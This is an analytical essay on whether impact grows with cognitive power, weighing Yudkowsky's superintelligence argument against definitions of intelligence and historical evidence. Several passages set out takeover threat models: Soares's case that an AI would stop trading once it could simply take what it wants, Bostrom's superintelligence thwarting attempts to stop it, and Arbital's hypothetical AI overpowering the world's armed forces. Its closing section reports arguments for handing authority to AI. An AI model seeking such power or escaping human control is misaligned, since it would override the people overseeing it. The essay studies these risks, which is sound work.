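# Is most of the value at stake in AI in superintelligence? The argument that impact grows with cognitive power

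## The argument in outline

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) in response to a question from the online magazine Edge about machines that think. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human artificial intelligence (AI). Yudkowsky starts with the story, which he calls apocryphal, that Willie Sutton said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. He argues that the most important issues in AI likewise concern superintelligence, "because that's where the utilons are—the value at stake." (A utilon is a notional unit of value.) He gives his reason in one sentence: "More powerful minds have bigger real-world impacts."

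He adds that someone can worry about superintelligence without thinking it is coming soon. Showing that it is decades away, or that current algorithms are not on a clear track toward general ability, does not refute him, since most of the future's value would still depend on smarter-than-human AI "if and when it is built". The answers became a book of 186 short pieces, and not all the contributors agreed with him. Häggström (2015), in *What I think about What to Think About Machines That Think*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's complaint in the book that such alarm calls distract people from a more pressing problem.

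### The terms

Under the standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An earlier version, in his *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those domains. It excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one thing. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual could, but they are not unified enough to count as one intellect, and they are worse than a single person at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence runs on and what its goals are, and its goals matter a good deal later in the argument.

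Near-term AI means the systems in use now or expected within a few years, together with their effects. These systems can be powerful. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how often prime numbers occur and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. In software, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a human engineer roughly twelve hours (with a confidence interval from about 5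 to 66 hours), compared with five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. By November the evaluation group METR was finding that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and had become harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The same systems do much worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard it sets for employees. Near-term AI can therefore do some things that no mathematician had managed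 and still fall short of a competent colleague, so it does not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers "virtually all domains".

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, or goals that are good. The two can differ. For example, a system that serves a small group of owners at everyone else's expense does what its makers intend, and Bostrom lists this among the dangers. Yudkowsky's essay is about the second sense, how to build a superintelligence that pursues outcomes that are good for intelligent life over the long run. He uses Bostrom's name for this, the value loading problem.

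Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. It can be used to compare likely issues that have little value at stake with unlikely issues that have a lot. The value at stake in an issue is the difference between the best and worst outcomes that remain open. Suppose that one issue is certain to arise and has 100 units of value at stake, while a second has a one in ten chance of arising but would have 5,000 units at stake. In expectation, the first has 1 × 100 = 100 units at stake and the second has 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. Ranking by expected value therefore puts the second issue first, even though there is a nine in ten chance that it will never arise.

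### The premises

Yudkowsky does not number his steps, and he argues for some of them at much greater length than others. Laid out in order, with the steps he takes for granted written in, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An agent's impact on the world grows with its cognitive power.
2. Minds far above the human level are possible, and people will probably build them.
3. Whether the result is good or bad is still open.
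4. People should rank questions by the expected value at stake in them.

Therefore the most important questions about AI concern superintelligence. A rider goes with the conclusion: it holds whether superintelligence arrives soon or late.

Premise 1 is the scaling claim, that impact grows with cognitive power. Cognitive power here means an agent's ability to find and carry out plans that reach its goals, as far as this ability comes from its thinking and not from its money or office. Yudkowsky states the claim without qualification, and a little later he says more strongly that if an extremely powerful mind is around, what it wants is probably what will happen. The stronger form helps the argument because "bigger minds, bigger impacts" alone implies only that a superintelligence matters more than a lesser system does. For *most* of the value to be at stake in superintelligence, impact has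 to rise steeply enough that more value depends on superintelligence than on all the weaker systems together.

The second premise supplies the probability in the expected-value sum, but Yudkowsky says almost nothing about it in the essay. He describes what would be at stake if someone built such a system, so a reader who thought the chance of that was zero could accept everything he says and still not care. An argument that the chance is substantial has to come from other writers.

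Yudkowsky spends most of the essay on premise 3. He starts from David Hume's 1739 observation that statements about how the world is do not by themselves imply statements about how it ought to be. In modern terms, he says, an agent has a picture of the world and a separate set of preferences over outcomes, and the preferences contain information that the picture does not. He asks the reader to compare two futures a hundred million years off. In one, an intergalactic civilization of strange and varied minds is flourishing, and most of them are happy most of the time. In the other, something has turned most of the available matter into paperclips. Any mind that prefers the first future has some step in its workings that introduces the preference, and one can imagine a slightly different mind in which that step produces the opposite preference. The second mind need not be any less intelligent,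 and it has no false belief about paperclips that more thinking would correct.

That shows at most that a superintelligence *could* have terrible goals. Yudkowsky also thinks that well-meaning builders could build one with such goals by accident. He imagines a system that learns what to value from examples, and whose makers show it pictures of happy, smiling people, labelled as good. At first it makes actual people smile, and early tests reveal no problem. Later, when it is intelligent enough to invent molecular nanotechnology, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces, which is what its builders programmed but not what they wanted. He thinks the problem is solvable but technically hard, and that people may have to get it right the first time they build something smarter than themselves.

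The argument needs premise 3 because value at stake is a difference between outcomes. If a superintelligence were bound to turn out well, or bound to turn out badly, the best and worst outcomes would be the same, and nothing would be at stake in how it turned out, however large its impact. Large impact therefore supports the argument only while its direction is undecided. This is also why Yudkowsky applies Sutton's rule a second time, within the topic of superintelligence, and concludes that value loading is the most important issue there, since the system's goals would determine the direction of its impact.

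Premise 4 is Sutton's rule with value in place of money. It ranks questions by how much depends on the answer, not by how much an extra year of someone's work would change that answer.

None of the four premises contains a date. Premise 2 is that people will probably build minds much more intelligent than humans at some time. An argument that they won't do so before 2080 is therefore compatible with all four premises, but an argument that they never will, or that such minds are impossible, contradicts premise 2. Yudkowsky uses Stuart Russell's comparison to aliens who announce that they will arrive in sixty years to argue that a distant date is no reason for indifference.

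### Where it comes from

Parts of the argument are much older than the essay. Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a mathematician and the former chief statistician on Turing's wartime code-breaking team, argued that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) contains an early form of premise 3, together with a concern for alignment. It says the outcome will be either utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem, and that the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

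The better-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good differed from Yudkowsky on two points. His paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he thought the danger lay partly in not having one. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not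 happen. Yudkowsky's rider means that a missed forecast of this kind does not count against the argument.

All four premises appear in Bostrom's 2003 paper. He argues that a superintelligence would be very powerful because it would plan better than people and because of the technologies it could develop. Quite possibly, he says, it would have no rival and could thwart any attempt to stop it. He sees no good reason to assign a negligible probability to its being created within the lifetime of some people then alive. He thinks that whether things go well depends on the goals its designers give it at the start. He also argues that the consequences are so enormous that even someone who sees only a small chance of it happening soon should give the prospect serious thought. This is expected-value reasoning, though he doesn't call it that. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), his answer to an earlier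 Edge question, also comes close to stating the rider. It says that the wait for human-level AI might be a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that nobody could know which.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the case to a much wider public. It is best remembered for its comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the book draws the parallel with humanity's position beside a machine superintelligence. The publisher, Oxford University Press, says in its description, "Perhaps it is the most important topic." Bostrom thinks extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are somewhat more likely, relative to anything in between, than do the AI researchers whose survey answers he reports. Premise 3 requires a wide spread of this sort for the value at stake to be large.

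The most orderly statement of the argument came from Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, in the same year as his essay. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote *Four Background Claims* to state what he assumed when he called the institute's mission important. His claims do not correspond one to one to the premises above.

| Soares's claim | Where it fits |
|---|---|
| 1. People have a general intelligence, which lets them solve problems in fields of very different kinds | Background to premises 1 and 2: there is a general ability for machines to have more of |
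| 2. AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans | Premise 2 |
| 3. If people create highly intelligent AI systems, the decisions of those systems will shape the future | Premise 1, at the top of the scale |
| 4. Highly intelligent AI systems will not be beneficial by default | Premise 3, in a stronger form |

Claim 4 is stronger than premise 3, which requires only that the direction be open. Soares holds that the direction will be bad unless people solve certain technical problems first. Premise 4 has no corresponding claim. It comes from Soares's remark under claim 3 that anyone who cares about the future would be prudent to research the processes with the most leverage over it.

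Soares also argues for premise 2, which the Edge essay leaves unsupported. The genus *Homo* split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, which is very little time for natural selection. He argues that whatever separates human intelligence from that of other apes therefore cannot be extremely complicated, and that engineers should be able to find it. He also sees no reason to think that evolution stopped at the physical limit. Physics seems to permit a simulated human brain running at thousands of times normal speed, and he expects that machines could reason better as well as faster. He thought human-equivalent AI was likely within a century, barring catastrophe.

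Soares called claim 3 the most uncertain of the four. It is also the closest to Yudkowsky's sentence about more powerful minds. Soares considers the opposing view that no AI system, however intelligent, could ever out-compete humanity as a whole, because the world is too competitive, and that machines would have to work with people and join the economy like everyone else. He agrees that an AI system would have strong reasons to trade at first. One built to collect stamps would probably start by earning money to buy them. But an agent that cares only about its own goals keeps trading only as long as trade brings it more than taking what it wants, and a large enough lead in technology or strategy would make taking the better option. So for him claim 3 depends on whether an AI system could gain such a lead. He expects that it could, because technologically superior groups have often dominated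 their rivals, people coordinate slowly and badly compared with what software could do, and a machine that did science faster than people do could invent things that they have not.

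## What cognitive power means

When Yudkowsky writes about more powerful minds, he assumes that one mind can have more of something than another. People have tried several times to define that something, and the scaling claim is true by definition in some versions but could be false in others.

### Reward across many environments

The best-known formal measure comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007). Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions, most of which describe an individual who succeeds at something in surroundings that the individual doesn't fully know in advance. They condensed these into one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

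They expressed this mathematically using reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. For example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Goals are represented only by the rewards, so the framework covers any task that someone can score.

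An agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ | One environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history |
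| E | The set of all environments that are computable and in which the total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ in the sum, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Υ(π) | The agent's score |

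The weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe an environment, so an environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Collecting 80% of the possible reward in the simpler environment therefore adds about 800 times as much to the score as a perfect performance in the more complex one. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to build in Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

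Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and the machine is useless in the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher. The top score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which considers every environment it might be in and every way the future might go. Nobody can build AIXI. Nor can anyone calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so they suggest that some learning algorithms might score nearly as high as a human.

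The measure separates good thinking from good luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note a sensible player has worked this out and says "Yes", but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A player who had missed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter count "Yes" as the more intelligent answer because it was the best choice given what the player knew. Choices of that kind earn more reward over a large number of environments.

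Legg and Hutter's measure also separates an agent's ability from its position, although they don't discuss this. V compares agents in the same environment, with the same actions open to them. If an environment puts the player in command of an army, every agent gets that army, so any difference in reward must come from what the agents do with it.

The measure is only loosely connected to impact. The scaling claim is about effects in one environment, the actual world. A program that described the actual world would presumably be very long, so its weight in the sum would be tiny, and an agent's score would hardly depend on how well the agent did there. A high score is a reason to expect large effects only if the skills that earn reward in simple environments also work in the actual world.

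### Hitting small targets

Yudkowsky's own measure starts from outcomes. To use it, Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) explains, one needs the agent's preferences and some way of counting possible outcomes. Rank the outcomes from best to worst in the agent's eyes. Find the fraction, p, that are at least as good as the outcome the agent actually got. The agent's optimization power, in bits, is

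log₂(1/p)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the agent gets its favourite. Then p is 1/1,024, and the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. If it gets its second choice, p is 2/1,024 and it has exerted 9 bits. Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so 20 bits is enough to hit a target of about one in a million. In an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky used the example of a Toyota Corolla. Better cars are possible, but almost no arrangement of the same atoms is a car, so even an ordinary car is a tiny target.

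The number of bits depends on what we assume would happen otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) represents this with a default distribution, the probabilities of the various outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. An outcome that was already likely counts as only a few bits of optimisation.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post *Measuring Optimization Power* described cases in which bits don't track impact or difficulty. One imagined an AI system that wants only to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. It can never exert more than about one bit, since half the outcomes already satisfy it. Yet it might vaporize the coin and then build a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) to power a search of the universe, in case the coin had somehow survived. Another commenter asked about writing ten million binary digits that are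 all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, more than for writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song, which is obviously harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program for it, and that it would be the harder of the two for someone trying strings at random. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of how small a target is, but it means that they don't measure how much thinking it took to hit the target.

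The economist Robin Hanson raised the most important objection here. He said it was unclear how Yudkowsky's idea of intelligence differed from wealth and power. Rich and powerful people also bring about unlikely things they want. A later commenter described a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve goals that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

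Yudkowsky agreed that raw bits were not intelligence. He proposed dividing them by the resources used, and summed up intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. "Cross-domain" refers to the range of problems an optimizer can handle. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. He included "efficient" to rank engineers above natural selection, which has produced butterflies but took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms to do it.

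Within days he had given up on the division as a serious formula. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) he considers one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind may well be much better designed, because 80-bit solutions are so much rarer. He says he really meant a ranking of minds by what they achieve *with the same resources*. This may leave some pairs of minds unranked and doesn't produce a number, but it answers Hanson better than the formula did, because the village idiot loses his advantage once Einstein has the password too.

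### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book doesn't offer a formula. It distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take, which Katja Grace's reading guide, *Superintelligence 5* (2014), summarizes:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It gets better as people add more of them or organize them better, and it does best on work that divides into parts. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, give Bostrom's threshold: its overall performance across many very general domains must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system. That is a high bar for existing companies and governments.
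- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

Bostrom thinks the three would be good at different tasks at first, but that any one could eventually produce the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things. He expects digital minds to have large hardware advantages. Their components could run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster, and their owners could copy them at will.

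Grace's notes show why "ten times as much cognitive power" may have no single meaning. Someone looking for a fact on the internet would find it ten times sooner if they ran at ten times normal speed. Ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one, and it isn't obvious what ten times the quality would be. So impact could grow with one form of cognitive power but not with another. A thousand extra copies of an AI might transform a project that divides into a thousand parts and do very little for one that doesn't.

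In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor argues that Bostrom switches between three meanings of "intelligence". Sometimes, Fodor says, Bostrom means the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that humans do, which supports the conclusion that a superintelligence could persuade people, hack computers and do science. To argue that a machine could raise its own intelligence faster and faster, he has to treat intelligence as a single quantity, rather like IQ. And when he argues that a superintelligence could care about nothing but paperclips, he means skill at prediction and planning. Fodor finds it hard to believe that a mind that was good at *everything* humans do, including moral reflection, would keep such a goal.

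A commenter replied that self-improvement does not require intelligence to be a single quantity, because a system could improve several abilities at once. The commenter added that some people with a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy have had terrible aims. Both replies seem right, but Fodor's complaint still applies to anyone who defines intelligence narrowly as planning and then assumes without argument that skill at persuasion and science comes with it.

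### The circularity problem

A stronger form of Hanson's objection applies Legg and Hutter's definition literally to historical figures. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains, Stalin has a strong claim to be the most intelligent person in history, because he got what he wanted in party politics, industry, war and diplomacy against determined opponents. Hardly anyone believes that he was. More importantly, the definition makes the scaling claim empty. Anyone who gets their way on a large scale counts as highly intelligent for that very reason, so no observation could show high intelligence and large effects occurring separately.

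The obvious fix is to define intelligence as skill at abstract reasoning, such as proving theorems or mentally rotating shapes. This definition avoids the problem with Stalin and makes the scaling claim an empirical one. But the claim may then be false, since the people who are best at abstract reasoning mostly don't hold power.

Either definition would be acceptable if people kept to it, but using both in one argument causes problems. The evidence that AI systems are becoming more intelligent is largely evidence of abstract reasoning in mathematics and programming, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis or software tasks that take an engineer twelve hours. The conclusion that such systems will have enormous effects is about the ability to get one's way. Someone who infers the second from the first because both are called "intelligence" has skipped the step that most needs support, which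 is showing that better abstract reasoning makes a system better at getting its way.

Yudkowsky comes close to the empty version in *Optimization*, which says that an AI with only a very weak ability to steer the future toward what it prefers could not do humanity much good or much harm. This is almost true by definition for effects the AI intends, but a system that is bad at achieving its goals can still do a great deal of damage by accident if it controls something important. Yudkowsky doesn't rely much on a definition, though. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares asking for a definition of intelligence to asking early scientists what they mean by "fire" when they have just asked why fire is hot. They would be wise to point at the bright hot stuff coming out of the sticks, and not to build a theory of combustion into the question. Similarly, he argues, if something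 is powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere, it hardly matters whether anyone calls it intelligent. This is a good answer to people who say that machines can't be dangerous because they don't *really* think, but it doesn't help with the scaling claim, because it identifies a powerful mind by the size of its effects.

The simplest reply for defenders of the claim is that intelligence can be an important cause of power without being the only one. Charisma, appetite for power and willingness to take risks matter too, but nobody expects a person with an IQ of 70 to become president. This reply accepts that the claim is empirical, and it is plausible. However, the example only suggests that power requires some minimum of intelligence, not that more intelligence keeps adding power. It is much less clear that ten more IQ points would make a successful politician more effective, and some people think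 they would make the politician less effective by replacing quick instinct with hesitation.

Another reply, which is correct, is that "abstract reasoning" is too narrow. Reading people, persuading them and holding a coalition together are also cognitive skills that a machine could learn, so any useful definition should include them. But including them brings back the original difficulty unless the definition also excludes the power that came with Stalin's office.

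Another argument is that comparisons among people are the wrong evidence. Humans are all fairly close in intelligence, so each needs the cooperation of others, and who gets it depends on authority and trust. A machine that could copy itself would need others much less, so the better comparison is between humans and lions. If so, the case against the scaling claim is weaker, but this argument is empirical and doesn't define cognitive power.

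One proposal avoids this circularity by defining intelligence as the ability to predict what will happen from past experience, with no mention of goals or success. An excellent forecaster with no influence then counts as intelligent, which seems right. But prediction alone changes nothing, so the claim that impact grows with cognitive power would need a further premise about turning predictions into plans and plans into results.

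### Definitions that start from impact

Some writers avoid the term "intelligence" and instead define the capability that worries them. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025) proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents that outdo even the best human groups at acting strategically in the real world. The relevant skills are those of top chief executives, military officers and statesmen, and include predicting what people and groups will do, persuading and manipulating them, delegating, building coalitions, and planning and acquiring resources over several years. An agent can qualify without other skills, such as solving a Rubik's cube by hand, because it can pay people who have them.

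This definition is more useful than "superintelligence" for describing when humans would lose control, because it leaves out abilities that don't matter for that purpose. It fails as a measure of cognitive power because it deliberately includes resources. A reader commented that an agent on a laptop with little money would not defeat humanity, however good its strategy. The author replied that such an agent wouldn't count as strategically superhuman, because it would lack the resources to take action that rivals the most capable human groups, and that a system sealed inside a simulation has no strategic power at all. The definition therefore already implies that strategically superhuman agents have large effects. The reader also remarked that a system with human-beating strategy and $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage, but it's unclear how much of that damage would come from the strategy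 and how much from the money.

The threshold also rises as people use AI tools to become better strategists, so an agent that would have qualified one year might not qualify the next, even if it thinks just as well. The author accepts this, and it makes sense for a definition about who would win a contest, but an agent's cognitive power should not fall because someone else's has risen.

*Advanced agent properties*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, takes a looser approach. It uses "advanced" as a placeholder for AI systems powerful enough to need special safety methods and to be decisive in large-scale events, and lists properties that might make a system advanced. Many of these are purely cognitive, such as choosing actions by their expected consequences, modeling the minds of its programmers, or understanding that it runs on a computer that people can switch off. Others are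 abilities to produce something in the world, such as quickly self-replicating factories or molecular nanotechnology. The article's stated aim is to predict which cognitive thresholds could lead to which real-world abilities, which makes sense only if the two are different. One reader's conclusion that "advanced" just means able to have a large impact therefore fits the label but not the whole list.

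One item on the list, the capacity to win from a position of great material disadvantage, separates ability from resources better than anything in the strategic definition. In Go, a superhuman player might beat the human champion even after giving away a two-stone lead. Arbital extends the idea to an AI that starts with $1,000 and takes over the stock market in a month, or that defeats the world's combined armed forces with a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. Nobody has observed anything like the last two, and they may be impossible. But they are the right kind of test, because starting resources can't explain a win by an agent that began with almost none.

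### Ability with position held equal

The definition of cognitive power counts only what comes from an agent's thinking, not from its resources or authority. The test above and the ranking that Yudkowsky fell back on show how to separate the two. The agent with more cognitive power is the one that would get further toward the same goal from the same starting position, with equal money, staff, information and authority. Chance can decide a single attempt, so the comparison has to cover many attempts and many kinds of goal.

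Stalin is no longer a special difficulty, because much of what he did as ruler depended on an army, a police force and a party that would have obeyed someone else in his place. His cognitive power is whatever advantage he would have had over other people in the same job. The planning that won him the job also counts towards it, but the luck doesn't. Cognitive power includes persuasion and political judgement as well as mathematics, so success at proofs alone isn't enough to infer great cognitive power.

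Computers are a borderline case between thinking and resources. A person's brain is clearly part of the thinker and their bank balance is not, but an AI system can buy more chips and use them to think faster or run more copies of itself. It seems best to count the hardware a system is running on as part of its thinking, since otherwise Bostrom's speed superintelligence would have no more cognitive power than an ordinary person. Money that could buy more hardware counts as a resource until someone spends it.

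This definition still makes it trivial that, from equal positions, the agent with more cognitive power tends to get closer to its goals. It doesn't follow that this agent changes the world more, because two agents can be equally good at planning and want very different amounts of change, as the AI with the coin shows. The definition also leaves open how much further better planning gets an agent from the same position, and how often it puts the agent in a better position to plan from. The scaling claim depends on the answers to both questions, which depend on the world.

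## Does impact grow with cognitive power?

Thinking changes the world only if it leads to action. An agent with great cognitive power can invent technology, or persuade and coordinate people. A machine can also run faster or in many copies, and people who trust its decisions can give it authority. Whether the scaling claim is true depends on how much impact an agent can gain in these ways if it starts in the same position as everyone else. The evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

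### Humans and other animals

Defenders of the claim usually begin with the human species. Lukas Gloor does so in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing future suffering. He writes that humans are the most intelligent animals and completely dominate the others whenever their interests conflict. Strength doesn't explain this, since a chimpanzee is stronger than a person of the same weight. The difference in brains also looks modest beside the difference in effects. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but humans have changed the climate and left chimpanzees to survive in the forests that remain.

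But people had much the same brains 50,000 years ago, when there were at most a few million of them, living by hunting and gathering. The enormous growth in human impact since then can't have come from growth in individual cognitive power. Most of it came from accumulated culture. Each generation inherits tools, methods and institutions and adds a little to them, and by now no single person knows how to make a computer chip from raw materials. A modern human can draw on thousands of years of other people's discoveries, while a chimpanzee inherits very little of the kind, so the difference in their impact isn't due to brains alone.

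A defender can answer that chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate culture and have accumulated hardly any, so something about human minds made the accumulation possible. I think this is right, but the comparison then suggests a threshold above which a species slowly becomes powerful by building on its own past. Gloor quotes Bostrom's remark that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", since they were the first to do so. If so, humans are only just above the threshold, and nobody has seen what happens far above it.

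An AI system, however, would not have to repeat the slow process of building up culture. Developers train these systems on a large share of what people have written, so a new system starts with much of the culture that took humans thousands of years to build. If it then thinks better than people do, it will be adding to the same stock of knowledge as they are.

### Inventing technology

Soares's claim that highly intelligent machines would shape the future rests partly on human history, in which technologically superior groups have often dominated their rivals. In 1532, for example, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men, who had steel, guns and horses, though civil war and European diseases had already weakened the Incas. Conquests like this are good evidence that better technology brings power but poor evidence that greater intelligence does, because there is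 no reason to believe that the Spaniards were cleverer than the Incas. They had inherited their steel and ships from a much larger network of societies that had been exchanging inventions for thousands of years. The history supports the scaling claim only if greater cognitive power also produces better technology.

Impact often grows with cognitive power, but the benefits need not go to the inventor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that intelligence doesn't bring personal power, using the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty and was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave. The example does show that intelligence can fail to bring power. But steam engines changed the world a great deal, so Trevithick had far more impact than most of the people who were richer than he was. His case therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that more powerful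 minds have bigger impacts, but counts against the stronger claim that what a powerful mind wants is probably what will happen.

An AI system that invents things for a company is in Trevithick's position as long as the company decides what to do with the inventions. The system's impact could be enormous, but the company's goals would influence the direction of that impact more than the system's own goals would.

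### Persuading and coordinating people

Patel argues that real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Donald Trump's power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, not from being better at planning than everyone else. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because they are designed to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He suspects that extreme power correlates even less with skill at abstract reasoning than with height, though he gives no figures.

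He says machines could be good at politics, since a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But AI systems are currently getting smarter by training on economically valuable tasks like coding, and he thinks this kind of progress is not strongly correlated with power.

Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, whereas a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. His explanation is that intelligence has spillovers. People in smarter societies save more and cooperate more, and together can build things like semiconductors and space shuttles, so much of what an intelligent person produces goes to others. Trevithick got little out of his engine, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it acquire a global empire.

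The correlation between IQ and success across nations is weaker evidence than it seems. Rich countries have better schools and better-fed children, and both raise test scores, so some of the causation must run from success to IQ. But the idea of spillovers doesn't depend on that correlation. If the benefits of intelligence go mainly to the group, then a technology that comes in large numbers shouldn't be compared to one person who fails to become president. One of Patel's readers made this point, adding that AI systems face far fewer barriers in communicating with each other than with people. Most of the spillovers from a population of cooperating AI systems might therefore stay within that population.

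### Running faster and in many copies

Gloor's clearest example of what speed and copying could do is whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would reproduce a particular brain's computation in software. He asks the reader to imagine emulations of the best AI scientists, copied a hundred times and run as a well-coordinated team, fast enough to do years of research in weeks or even days. The operators periodically reset them to a well-rested state so that they don't need to sleep. The team would get through far more thinking than any human laboratory, even though none of the copies is cleverer than the original scientist.

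The benefit of faster thinking depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, with four spent on reasoning and design and six on trials in patients. If the thinking runs a thousand times faster, those four years shrink to about a day and a half, but the trials still take six years, so the whole project is only about 1.7 times as fast. Making the thinking a million times faster would save only about another day and a half. Copies help by letting more projects run at once. A hundred teams could develop a hundred drugs in the same six years, as long as there were enough clinics and patients for all the trials.

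The argument is stronger for AI research, because much of it takes place on computers. But experiments still need hardware that somebody has to build and power, and a hundred copies of an AI that share one data center have to wait their turn to run them.

### Being given authority

An agent with no power of its own can have large effects if people decide to follow its judgement. In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should follow AI's judgement. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills attributed this to people familiar with the company's internal discussions.

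People who hold this view often cite self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they say, it is logical for people to drive much less, if at all. By the same reasoning, if an AI system had proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, to keep it from taking charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

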